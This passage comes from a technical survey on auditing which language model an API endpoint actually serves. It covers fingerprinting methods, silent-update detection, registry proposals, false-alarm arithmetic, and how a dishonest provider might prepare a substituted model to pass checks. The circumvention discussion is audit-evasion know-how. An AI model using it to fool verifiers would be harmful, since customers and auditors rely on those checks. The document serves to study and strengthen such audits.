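Tong and colleagues compare their signal to a biometric fingerprint because it is present from the start. They credit Francis Galton's *Finger Prints* (1892) with the idea that a fingerprint is unique to one person and essentially permanent. They consider other signals called model fingerprints closer to traits that a person acquires while growing up, because those signals form during training.

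Unlike a finger, which belongs to one person, a set of random weights can be the starting point for many models. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests and a copy retrained to accept them should both match the same starting weights, so SeedPrints can't help the safety auditor tell them apart. Two teams that used the same code and the same seed would also start from identical weights, even if neither copied the other. This is plausible because many programmers use 42 as their seed.

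SeedPrints also requires the tester to feed in raw vectors, bypassing the step that turns text into tokens, and to read either the internal activations or the score of every possible token. In practice, the tester needs both sets of weights. A developer can therefore use it on weights that a rival has published, but not on a service that only answers requests.

### When the settings change but the weights don't

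A check for the same weights should ignore anything else that the provider adjusts, and a change of temperature alone can be enough to upset it. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, measured how far such changes move a model's fingerprint. They gave 41 checkpoints the same 100 prompts, repeated this 32 times at each setting, and turned the answers into points in space. They then compared the resulting clouds of points using squared Hellinger distance:

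*H*² = 1 − ∫ √(*p*(*x*) *q*(*x*)) d*x*

Here *p* and *q* are the two distributions. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Besides temperature, Hu and colleagues varied top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its most likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.7, for example, the model chooses only among the most likely tokens that together have a probability of 70%.

| Compared | Average distance |
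|---|---|
| The same model and settings, measured twice | 0.728 |
| Top-p 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.921 |
| Two models of one family | 0.943 |
| Temperature 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.975 |
| Two models of different families | 0.988 |
| Temperature 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.992 |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 therefore moved the fingerprint slightly further than switching to another model of the same family. The first row shows that this scale exaggerates differences, since even an unchanged model is far from 0. But the temperature change still moved the fingerprint further when Hu and colleagues repeated the measurements and when they pooled both sets. If an auditor enrolled a model at a temperature of 1.0 and the provider then changed the default to 0.8, this comparison could wrongly suggest that the provider had substituted another model.

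Their method, DistDNA, deals with this by enrolling each model at several settings, much as one might photograph a face from several angles. For each of 115 checkpoints, they collected eight reference fingerprints, each at a random temperature and top-p between 0.7 and 1.0. A fingerprint consists of four answers to each of 20 prompts. Software converts every answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. DistDNA then compares two fingerprints one prompt at a time:

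distance² = average *k*(*a*, *a*′) + average *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*)

The *a*s are the answers in one fingerprint, the *b*s are those in the other, and *k* measures similarity and equals 1 for identical answers. If the two sources answer alike, an *a* resembles a *b* about as much as it resembles another *a*, and the distance is close to 0. DistDNA averages the squared distance over the 20 prompts and picks the checkpoint whose reference is nearest among the 920.

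Hu and colleagues tested every checkpoint at 36 combinations of temperature and top-p, with some values as low as 0.1, well outside the range of the references. The nearest reference belonged to the right checkpoint 81.29% of the time. A classifier trained on the same references was right 89.93% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. The checkpoints were small, with no more than about 7 billion parameters, but the nearest reference was also right 86.82% of the time on 86 commercial services.

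Using several references seems to help a lot. In an earlier experiment with 30 checkpoints, the classifier's accuracy rose from 82% with one reference per checkpoint to 99% with eight. The eight references covered a wider range of settings, but they also gave the classifier eight times as many answers to learn from, which may explain part of the gain. The experiment didn't separate the two effects.

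Every model in the main test was among the 115 candidates, so the right answer was always on the list. Hu and colleagues also tested models they had not enrolled, adding a filter meant to reject them while accepting about 95% of enrolled models. The filter still accepted 52% of the unenrolled models, and a simple limit on distance accepted 84%. These are poor results for verification, where the auditor is often worried about a model they have never seen.

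References may need renewing even if the weights don't change. When Hu and colleagues kept the references fixed and collected another batch of answers, the nearest reference was the right one only 72% of the time. A simpler version that averages the answers to each prompt was right 77% of the time. They attribute the weakness to variation between runs and suggest refreshing the references for the main version.

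### Changes in live services

In the best-known study of change in a live service, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) compared versions of the models behind ChatGPT. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the study showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially within months in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. But the versions were openly different, as Chauvin and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper. The study therefore shows how much an update can change a model, but provides little evidence about whether providers make changes silently.

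In later work, Chauvin and colleagues looked directly for silent changes by sending the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recording the log-probabilities of the first token in the reply. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because a server handles many customers' requests together and the mix slightly affects the arithmetic. The researchers therefore compared averages over 24 readings with averages over the next 24, and reported a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above what was normal for that endpoint.

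They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, whose users might reasonably expect the weights to stay the same. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At one host, Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, so the host had probably altered only the tokeniser.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues got no reply from two providers, and two others declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to adapters because, in the model they measured, one step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. The method's main limitation is that it can't tell new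 weights from new software or hardware.

For endpoints that don't return log-probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only text, based on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If *d* is the difference between the two tokens' scores and *T* is the temperature, then the model picks the first of them with probability:

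*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>)

With an exact tie, *d* is 0 and the model picks each token half the time. If a tiny update raises *d* to 0.01, *P* becomes 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, *P* becomes 99.995%, so a model that used to split evenly between two answers now almost always gives the same one. Exact ties would be rare if computers didn't round the scores. Chauvin and colleagues found prompts that produce such ties, which they call border inputs, for about three quarters of 131 endpoints.

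A border input is a highly impermanent signal, which is what the auditor needs. After a single step of fine-tuning, 87% of the time a model's answers differed more from the reference than an unchanged model's answers did.

Researchers monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change occurred because the host, Together AI, redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion on 29 January 2026, according to its changelog. The overall rate was about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the endpoints and the rules for counting a change were different.

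An endpoint's answers can shift even when the model's weights stay the same. Leshin and colleagues built Stability Monitor, which regularly sends an endpoint a fixed set of prompts and tests whether the distribution of answers has changed. In trials on their own server, it detected a new model, a new version, quantisation and different serving software at the next measurement. It also detected a change of temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, but only after 18 measurements. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a host called Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

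If a sensitive detector raises no alarm, therefore, the weights and the configuration are probably both unchanged. An alarm means that something has changed, but the tester needs other evidence to find out what.

Even the provider may not know. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three overlapping faults that had made Claude's answers worse since August:

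- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so that an English question might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares code for the chips, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

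Anthropic blamed infrastructure alone and did not say whether the misrouted requests reached the same weights. Customers may therefore have been getting the same checkpoint throughout, even though some of them were not getting the same behaviour.

The company's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside check might easily have missed it too. At the initial rate of 0.8%, an auditor sending 100 independent questions would have had a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and one odd answer in 100 would barely change a score. The requests also weren't independent. A user who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again, so one auditor could have seen a healthy service on the same day that another saw a faulty one.

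### Who certifies the new reference

After a real change, the old reference no longer describes what the endpoint runs, and the tester has to decide whether to enrol the new version. A tester who uses border inputs can't avoid this decision, because one model's border inputs are no more likely than chance to work for another model. Stability Monitor uses the same prompts for every model, and it enrols the new version automatically by taking its latest measurement as the new reference.

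This suits Leshin and colleagues' purpose, which was to record when an endpoint changes, but it would be a bad way to enforce an audit. If a provider replaced the audited model with a cheaper one, the system would raise one alarm, enrol the cheaper model and then report that the endpoint was stable. Comparing each day's log-probabilities with the previous day's has a similar weakness, since a provider could move far from the original model in small steps. An auditor has to keep the original reference and continue comparing the endpoint with it.

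When someone renews a passport, an official can check the new photograph against the old passport and the person's face. Nothing comparable connects an old checkpoint to a new one. A lineage test such as SeedPrints might show that the new checkpoint descends from the old one, but it requires both sets of weights. Even then, auditors would have to repeat the audit's tests to find out whether the approval should still apply to the new model.

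The provider knows best what has changed, but it may have something to hide, and some providers wouldn't discuss suspected changes with Chauvin and colleagues. With an open-weight model, anyone who can run the published file can make a new reference without the provider's help. For a closed model, the developer or an auditor with access would have to supply one. An auditor who signs a new reference without repeating the tests certifies only what the model does now, but others could easily mistake the signature for a renewed approval.

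*AI Identification* (2026), a proposal without experiments, would give this job to a registry. The developer calculates a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does. A second hash adds the company's code to produce the model's public identifier:

identifier = SHA-256(company code ‖ SHA-256(weights))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. An authority checks the submission, signs it and records it in a log that nobody can alter without being detected. Each entry has a status, such as undecided, passed, failed or retired, and a model must pass before anyone may deploy it in a regulated field. A significant change to the weights requires a new identifier.

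The proposal faces the conflict between lasting and change-sensitive signals. An identity should persist through minor adaptations, so that companies needn't repeat every certification, but even the smallest adaptation changes the hash. The proposal therefore adds a second signal, a similarity score between the old and new weights, and lets the authority decide how much change is acceptable. That score measures how much the weights have changed, which may be a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

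The developer doesn't share the weights with the authority, so the authority's signature can't confirm that the hash belongs to the tested model. To confirm this, an independent examiner would have to calculate the hash from the same file that was tested. A hash also can't be calculated from a model's answers. *AI Identification* proposes that deployed systems use a cryptographic proof to show that they correspond to a registered entry, but says that this proof doesn't authenticate individual replies. A customer could therefore look up a valid entry and still not know whether the registered weights produced a particular reply.

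OpenAI has been repointing chat-latest about every two months, so an auditor who needed that long for a thorough evaluation might finish each one after the model had been replaced. Certifying a dated snapshot is more realistic than certifying chat-latest, but the customer would have to request that snapshot by name, and someone would have to keep checking that the endpoint still matched the snapshot's reference.

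## Performance: error rates, cost and the number of false alarms

Anyone who keeps checking endpoints will eventually get an alarm, and how seriously to take it depends on the check's error rates. For a model check, a false nonmatch is a false alarm about an endpoint that is serving the advertised model, and a false match is a missed substitution.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes if a system makes enough decisions. Jain, Pankanti and colleagues (2004), in *Biometrics*, considered a false nonmatch rate of 2%, from a fingerprint contest that year. A system with that rate would have wrongly rejected about 4,000 of the roughly 200,000 passengers who then used New York's airports each day. They estimated that practical verification needs rates of about 0.1% for both false matches and false nonmatches. Published checks on models mostly have much higher error rates, although they cost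 very little to run.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat verification as a standard problem in statistics: could two sets of answers have come from the same source? Their test works as follows:

1. Choose some prompts. Most of their experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
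2. Collect an average of ten continuations per prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and as many from the endpoint, all at a temperature of 1.
3. Take pairs of continuations of the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Combine the average counts into a score: agreement within the trusted set + agreement within the endpoint's set − 2 × agreement between the sets.
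5. Find out how high the score gets by chance, by repeatedly drawing two sets from the trusted copy. Reject the endpoint if its score is higher than 95% of these.

In an invented example, the trusted copy returns "sunny and warm" and "sunny and mild" when asked about the weather, while the endpoint returns "grey and cold" and "grey and damp". Two answers from the same source match in two word positions, but answers from different sources match only on "and", so the score is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. A score close to 0 would suggest the same model, as it does in DistDNA, which applies the same formula to similarity of meaning.

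The last step sets the false nonmatch rate at 5% in advance, provided that an honest provider runs the model exactly as the auditor does. The false match rate depends on what the provider has changed, so it can't be set in advance. A test's power, the share of altered models it catches, is 1 minus the false match rate.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on five open models that they had quantised or watermarked. The median was 77.4%, so the test typically missed nearly a quarter of the alterations. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but few customers would mind that difference. When a model had been fine-tuned for a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

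Swapping in a different model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap in every trial, except for some swaps within the Llama family. It detected a swap between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in 75% of trials.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models. Hosts commonly run such models at 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy. The researchers also lowered the false nonmatch rate to 1% and ran each test ten times, counting an endpoint as a failure if the test rejected it at least half the time.

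Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.) Auditing an endpoint cost less than $1 with each set of prompts.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, 31 honest endpoints would produce about 0.3 false alarms, so chance can't explain 11 failures. But a failure doesn't show that the host was running another model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, yet its answers seemed to differ mainly in being less varied. All three of its published continuations of one prompt gave the same publisher and year for a book. A lower temperature could have caused this without any change to the weights. The test checks the weights and the serving configuration together, so a failure doesn't identify which of them is wrong.

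### One-word answers

Bruckner needed much shorter answers. The study used ten tasks, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour or a random city, or flipping a coin. Each task came in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 combinations. Bruckner gave most models each combination 30 times at a temperature of 1, and the expensive ones 15 times.

The answers were far from random. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53. GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57, and Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times. In the median cell, 71% of a model's answers were the same.

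Bruckner calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence separately for each cell. It is based on entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers that are answer *i*. A model that always says "heads" has an entropy of 0, and one that says "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The divergence between two sets of answers *p* and *q* is the entropy of the two sets mixed equally, minus the average of their separate entropies:

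*D*(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2

For these two coin-flippers, the mixture is 75% heads and 25% tails, with an entropy of 0.811. Their separate entropies average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.311. The distance between two models is the average divergence over all cells where both have enough answers.

Bruckner tested this distance as a check on 165 true claims and 27,060 false ones. With all 40 cells the equal error rate was 7.3%, and with fewer cells it rose only gradually:

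| Cells | Questions, at 15 per cell | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Going from 8 cells to 40 takes five times as many questions but removes less than a third of the errors. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since an audit with 16 cells costs from hundredths of a cent to a few cents. The whole study, with about 326,000 answers, cost $34.44.

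### What the 7.3% leaves out

The true claims were easier to verify than they would be in practice, because Bruckner split one collection of each model's answers into odd and even repetitions and compared the two halves. No time passed between the measurements, so any drift over the following months would add errors that the 7.3% doesn't include. Bruckner also describes the method as robust to rewording, but leaves testing this to future work.

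The false nonmatch rate of 7.3% comes from only 12 errors in 165 true claims, so it is compatible with an underlying rate of about 4% to 12%.

The false claims paired every model with every other. Judging by the family sizes that Bruckner reports, about 92% of them paired models from different families, but a dishonest provider would often substitute a model from the same family. Only about 2,100 of the false claims tested involved two models from the same family, and the check accepted about 2,000 false claims in total. A test could therefore have an average false match rate of 7.3% and still accept nearly every swap within a family. The real result can't be quite that extreme, because some models from different families also gave very similar answers, but Bruckner doesn't report a separate rate for same-family swaps.

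Changing hosts matters too, because customers will often compare one company's endpoint with a reference from another. The median distance between hosts of the same model was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers. A randomly chosen true claim had a smaller distance than a randomly chosen false one 97% of the time when both sets of answers came from the same collection, but 88% of the time when the reference came from another host.

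Bruckner had enough data for 34 pairs of hosts running nominally the same model. In ten of them, the distance was above the 5th percentile of distances between different models, meaning that the hosts were further apart than the most similar 5% of model pairs. This doesn't support Bruckner's conclusion that these ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. For example, GPT-4 at Azure and at OpenAI were 0.392 apart, below the median of 0.463 for different models. Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and Parasail was an extreme case, with a distance of 0.716.

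The ten pairs give a rough idea of the error rates to expect when the reference comes from another host. A threshold at the 5th percentile accepts 5% of false claims and rejects 10 of the 34 true ones, or 29%. The equal error rate across hosts would therefore be between 5% and 29%. Some of the ten may have involved endpoints that weren't serving the model they claimed to, in which case 29% is too high.

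The 7.3% covers only models that Bruckner could enrol. The catalogue listed 342 models, and many exclusions were reasonable, such as duplicates, moving aliases and models made only for code or medicine. Others look more like the failures to enrol that Jain and colleagues want researchers to report beside the error rates. Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, because the method needs an immediate answer. Bruckner also left out some flagship chat models that were billed at 40 to 60 tokens for a single visible word, which suggests hidden reasoning. Another model was too expensive, at $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. A customer paying for a top reasoning model therefore can't assume that the 7.3% applies to it.

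### Why so many alarms are false

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common substitution is, as well as on the error rates. Suppose that an auditor checks 1,000 endpoints, that 100 of them run a substituted model, and that both error rates are 7.3%:

- the check flags 92.7% of the 100 substitutions, or about 93;
- it also flags 7.3% of the 900 honest endpoints, or about 66.

About 41% of the alarms are therefore false. With *b* as the share of endpoints that are substituted, the general formula is:

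false share of alarms = (1 − *b*) × false nonmatch rate / [(1 − *b*) × false nonmatch rate + *b* × (1 − false match rate)]

The same check looks excellent in a dishonest market and nearly useless in an honest one:

| Substituted endpoints, of 1,000 | Substitutions flagged | Honest endpoints flagged | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| 100 | 93 | 66 | 41% |
| 500 | 464 | 37 | 7% |

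If the auditor used another host's answers as the reference, and the 5% and 29% error rates from the ten pairs held, the check would flag 95 of 100 substitutions and about 265 honest endpoints, so about 74% of the alarms would be false.

A pass is more informative than an alarm in these examples. With 100 substitutions and error rates of 7.3%, about 842 endpoints pass, and only seven of them are substituted. The chance that an endpoint is substituted therefore falls from 10% to less than 1% after a pass, but rises only to 59% after an alarm.

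Repeating the same test on the flagged endpoints may not remove many false alarms, because an honest host with an unusual configuration will probably fail it every time. If the second test's errors were independent of the first's, it would flag 86 of the 93 substitutions again but only five of the 66 honest endpoints, and about 5% of the remaining alarms would be false. The auditor would do better to use a different kind of check for the second round, or to allow for honest differences from the start.

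### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm, takes the second approach. It assumes that a change in configuration makes all the answers a little more or less surprising to the claimed model, while a provider that substitutes some requests produces individual answers that are very surprising. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model to score each answer:

*z* = Σ(*s<sub>t</sub>* − *H<sub>t</sub>*) / √(Σ*σ<sub>t</sub>*²)

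For each token in the answer, *s<sub>t</sub>* is its surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability), and *H<sub>t</sub>* and *σ<sub>t</sub>*² are the mean and variance of the surprisal of a token the model would choose at that point. An ordinary answer has a *z* near 0. The auditor finds the temperature at which the batch's scores add up to nearly 0, which cancels out most changes in settings. The check then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

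The false nonmatch rate depends heavily on which configurations count as legitimate. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B seems to serve it with a penalty that discourages the model from repeating words. When TokenRhythm left such penalties out of the legitimate configurations, the check flagged the developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits that used short answers. Including them lowered the rate to 3.5%. Across 26 apparently honest endpoints for Qwen and Gemma models, the highest false nonmatch rate was 6.9%, and most rates were below 0.5%.

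The check was good at detecting partial substitution, which saves a provider money while leaving most answers genuine. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the check raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. An audit cost less than 16 cents and also needed two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

However, the check rarely caught the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, when the developer's own platform served it and it gave long answers. The detection rate was at most 7%, even when this substitute answered a quarter of the requests. When another host served the same release, the check caught it 98% of the time with 200 requests and the same share of substituted answers.

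TokenRhythm also tried Model Equality Testing with a threshold loose enough to pass all the legitimate configurations. At that threshold, the test detected none of the 10% substitutions. A separate trial closer to the original procedure did no better, even when a substitute answered 25% of the requests. TokenRhythm adapted the other methods it compared with its own, so an independent trial might produce better results for them. But the result suggests that much of the original test's power came from flagging every difference in configuration as a fault.

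Two other papers deal with mixed traffic using only text. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the official service on questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, where a cheaper model is likely to answer differently. In simulations, it detected 95% of cases in which a substitute answered 15% of requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates in advance how many questions an audit needs, then estimates the share of requests the substitute answered if the auditor has enrolled that substitute. Chauvin and colleagues report that monitoring a single endpoint over time with their border inputs costs a thirtieth as much as with existing methods.

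### The audit of resellers

The 24 endpoints in *Real Money, Fake Models* belonged to three of 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. To estimate the error rates of LLMmap, the fingerprint test that 11 of the endpoints failed, and of Model Equality Testing, the researchers also set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model:

| Method | Honest endpoints flagged | Substitutions missed |
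|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

If all 24 reseller endpoints had served the models they advertised, a 3% false-alarm rate would have produced about 0.7 false alarms. Most of the 11 failures therefore probably reflect real differences, and substitution may be common enough in this market to make an alarm credible. But the rates come from only three genuine models, and the resellers' models may have been harder to recognise. Some of the failures may still be mistakes, as the earlier matches to more expensive relatives suggest.

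Passing the test didn't guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed LLMmap, but their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, against 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. If so, LLMmap identified the weights correctly, but a customer who relied on it would still have got many wrong answers to medical questions.

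LLMmap also matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, which seems far too good for a model of that size. LLMmap may have correctly detected that the endpoints differed from the official GPT-5 but misidentified the model they were running.

### From checking one name to searching for one

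Working out which model has been substituted is an identification task, so the chance of a false match depends on the number of candidates as well as the error rate. Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, gives the example of a system with a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison. Someone who isn't in a database of 2,000 people still has an 86% chance of matching at least one of them.

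At a false match rate of 7.3%, Jain and colleagues' approximation, the number of candidates times the false match rate, soon breaks down:

| Candidates | Candidates × false match rate | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 37% | 32% |
| 10 | 73% | 53% |
| 20 | 146% | 78% |
| 165 | 1,205% | over 99.99% |

The approximation works only while the product is small, so its result of 146% is not a valid probability. To search 165 models with the same overall risk as a single check, an auditor would need a false match rate of about 0.04% per comparison.

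The last column also assumes that false matches are independent, but they tend to cluster among related models, so the chance of getting none is higher than the formula gives. The product in the middle column is still useful as the average number of false matches, because that average doesn't require independence. An unlisted model compared with all 165 references would match about 12 of them on average.

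This affects how to interpret the match between Writer's Palmyra X5 and a Qwen model. Bruckner found it by comparing all 165 models with one another, rather than by setting out to check that pair. A threshold with a 7.3% false match rate would accept nearly 1,000 of the 13,530 pairs, so a match in such a search means little by itself. Palmyra stands out because its distance from Qwen was only 0.141. A threshold that strict would surely have a much lower false match rate, but Bruckner doesn't report it.

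An auditor can avoid choosing a threshold by always naming the nearest reference. When Bruckner guessed a model's family from the nearest model, the guess was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. This is useful for narrowing down the candidates, but far weaker than the verification results from the same answers.

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, get better results by adapting the questions to the service. If the service is a shopping assistant, another model writes a question about shopping that should have a fairly predictable answer. AdaptPrint then compares the service with each candidate model in three ways:

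- It puts the same question to the candidate and compares the answers.
- It gives the candidate the beginning of the service's answer and compares its continuation with what the service actually wrote next.
- It asks both a follow-up question, with the service's first answer as context.

The second and third comparisons should reduce the effect of hidden instructions, because the service's own words already reflect those instructions. Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates to choose from. With three initial questions, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases and among the top five in 92.1%. With one initial question, it identified the right model 56% to 66% of the time.

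The service receives only six requests, few enough to pass as an ordinary conversation. The 27 candidates answer 405 requests in total, and the whole test costs about 4.4 cents per service. Model Equality Testing, by comparison, ranked the right model first only 7.5% of the time, partly because it gave many candidates the same score. It does detect most swaps when it has only one claim to check.

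Ordinary content filters can also stop a check from collecting answers, which in biometrics would count as a failure to capture. When Li and colleagues gave the services a filter for off-topic questions, it rejected 92% of LLMmap's questions and 89% of Model Equality Testing's, but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54.

The 80.6% figure applies only when the right model is on the list. To handle unlisted models, AdaptPrint can give no answer unless the first candidate leads the second by a minimum margin. A larger margin rejects more unlisted models but also more correct answers.

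## Circumvention: how much a signal proves when the provider may be dishonest

The error rates given so far assume that nobody is trying to beat the check. Circumvention, the last of the seven criteria, covers the case where someone is. In biometrics it means how easily someone can fool the system by fraud, and the same definition applies to models.

A border officer owns the fingerprint scanner and can watch the traveller press a finger on it, so the traveller controls only the finger. A model's provider, by contrast, controls both the model and the channel that reports on it. Every answer, log-probability and token count passes through the provider's own software, so the provider could alter any of them before the verifier sees them.

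### Mistakes, swaps and prepared swaps

How much this matters depends on what the provider knows and wants:

- The provider may be honestly mistaken, as Anthropic was when a routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. It has no reason to interfere with a check and would probably be glad of the result.
- The provider may substitute a model without expecting anyone to check. The endpoint that Parikh found serving Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick still billed Gemma's token counts, so if the swap was deliberate, the provider evidently hadn't prepared for an audit.
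- The provider may substitute a model, know that someone will check, and prepare for it.

Published error rates mostly describe the first two cases, because researchers measure false matches on models that nobody has altered to pass the test. A prepared provider's chance of passing depends on its skill and effort, which trials on unaltered models cannot measure. Researchers have defeated existing output-based checks in published work, and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems states that statistical fingerprinting can be fooled.

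Yao and Juarez point out in *AuthPrint* that companies in other industries have already manipulated a product's performance to pass an audit and then sold something that damaged the climate or public health.

A few prepared providers can make a pass much less reassuring. In the earlier example, with 100 substitutions among 1,000 endpoints and error rates of 7.3%, a pass lowered the chance of substitution from 10% to less than 1%. If 50 of the 100 dishonest providers prepare well enough to always pass, about 888 endpoints pass, 54 of them substituted, so a pass lowers the chance only to 6%.

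### What fresh questions add

Biometric systems face a similar problem when someone holds a photograph up to a face scanner. One defence is a liveness test, which checks that a living person is present. The person might have to turn their head or read out random digits, which a photograph can't do.

Fresh questions do the same for models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists replay, in which a provider returns a stored reply to an identical or similar request, among the ways a provider might save money. The customer can prevent replay by including a nonce, a random number used only once, that a valid reply must depend on. Unpredictable questions also make it harder for the provider to prepare.

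Like a liveness test, a fresh question doesn't establish identity, so the auditor still needs a signal in the answer that shows which model produced it. A fresh question also doesn't show whether the provider treats the auditor like everyone else. If the provider treats the auditor differently, a correct answer shows only that the provider had access to the right model at that moment.

Freshness also conflicts with enrolment. Bruckner's one-word tasks work because the auditor has already recorded the trusted model's answers, but a new question has no recorded answer. An auditor with a trusted copy can put each new question to both models. Without one, the auditor could enrol a large secret pool of questions during a single period of access and use each question once. A pool of 10,000 would last for 100 checks of 100 questions.

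### Certifying a model and checking its outputs later

A provider can't recognise the auditor's questions if the auditor doesn't need any. AuthPrint, which Yao and Juarez designed for image generators, checks the images that ordinary users receive. Before release, in what they call the certification phase, the provider gives a trusted verifier access to the model:

1. The verifier secretly picks some pixel positions at random, for example 32 of them.
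2. The verifier generates many images with the model.
3. The verifier trains a neural network to look at an image and predict the values at the secret positions.

After release, any user can send the verifier an image that supposedly came from the certified model. The verifier calculates the average squared error of the network's predictions:

error = (1/*n*) Σ (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *f<sub>i</sub>*)²

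Here *n* is the number of secret positions, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted value at position *i*, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the actual value. The network was trained only on the certified model's images, so it should predict less accurately on images from any other model. The verifier accepts the image if the error is below a threshold agreed with the provider. It answers only yes or no, and the provider never learns the secret positions.

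Yao and Juarez tested this on StyleGAN2, an older image generator. The substitutes had the same architecture and differed only in their training data or in how developers had varied it. With a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine images, the false match rate was close to zero. The method was weaker at first at distinguishing Stable Diffusion 2.1 from five earlier versions, but improved with a larger network and more training images. It also withstood forgery attempts by a simulated provider with full access to the certified model.

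At that threshold one genuine image in 20 fails, so a single rejected image would be weak grounds for an accusation. The design also assumes that the provider uses the same model throughout certification. If the provider presented a different model, the verifier would have enrolled the wrong one. Yao and Juarez argue that the extra scrutiny at that stage would deter cheating, but the precedent they cite involves companies that cheated under that sort of scrutiny.

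An image contains many thousands of numbers, enough to hide a signal from the provider. A short text reply has far less room for one. The log-probabilities behind the text contain much more information than the text itself, including a signal that is unusually hard to imitate.

### The ellipse signature

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signal that comes from the last two steps of nearly every current language model. Before these steps, the model represents the text so far as a list *x* of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden dimension (4,096 for Llama 3 8B).

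The model first normalises the list. Leaving out a constant and a tiny correction that prevents division by zero, this means dividing the list by its own length as a vector:

*x̂* = *x* / √(*x*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *x<sub>d</sub>*²)

Every normalised list has length 1, so all of them lie on the surface of a sphere in *d* dimensions. The last layer then turns the list into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

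scores = *W*(*γ* ⊙ *x̂* + *β*)

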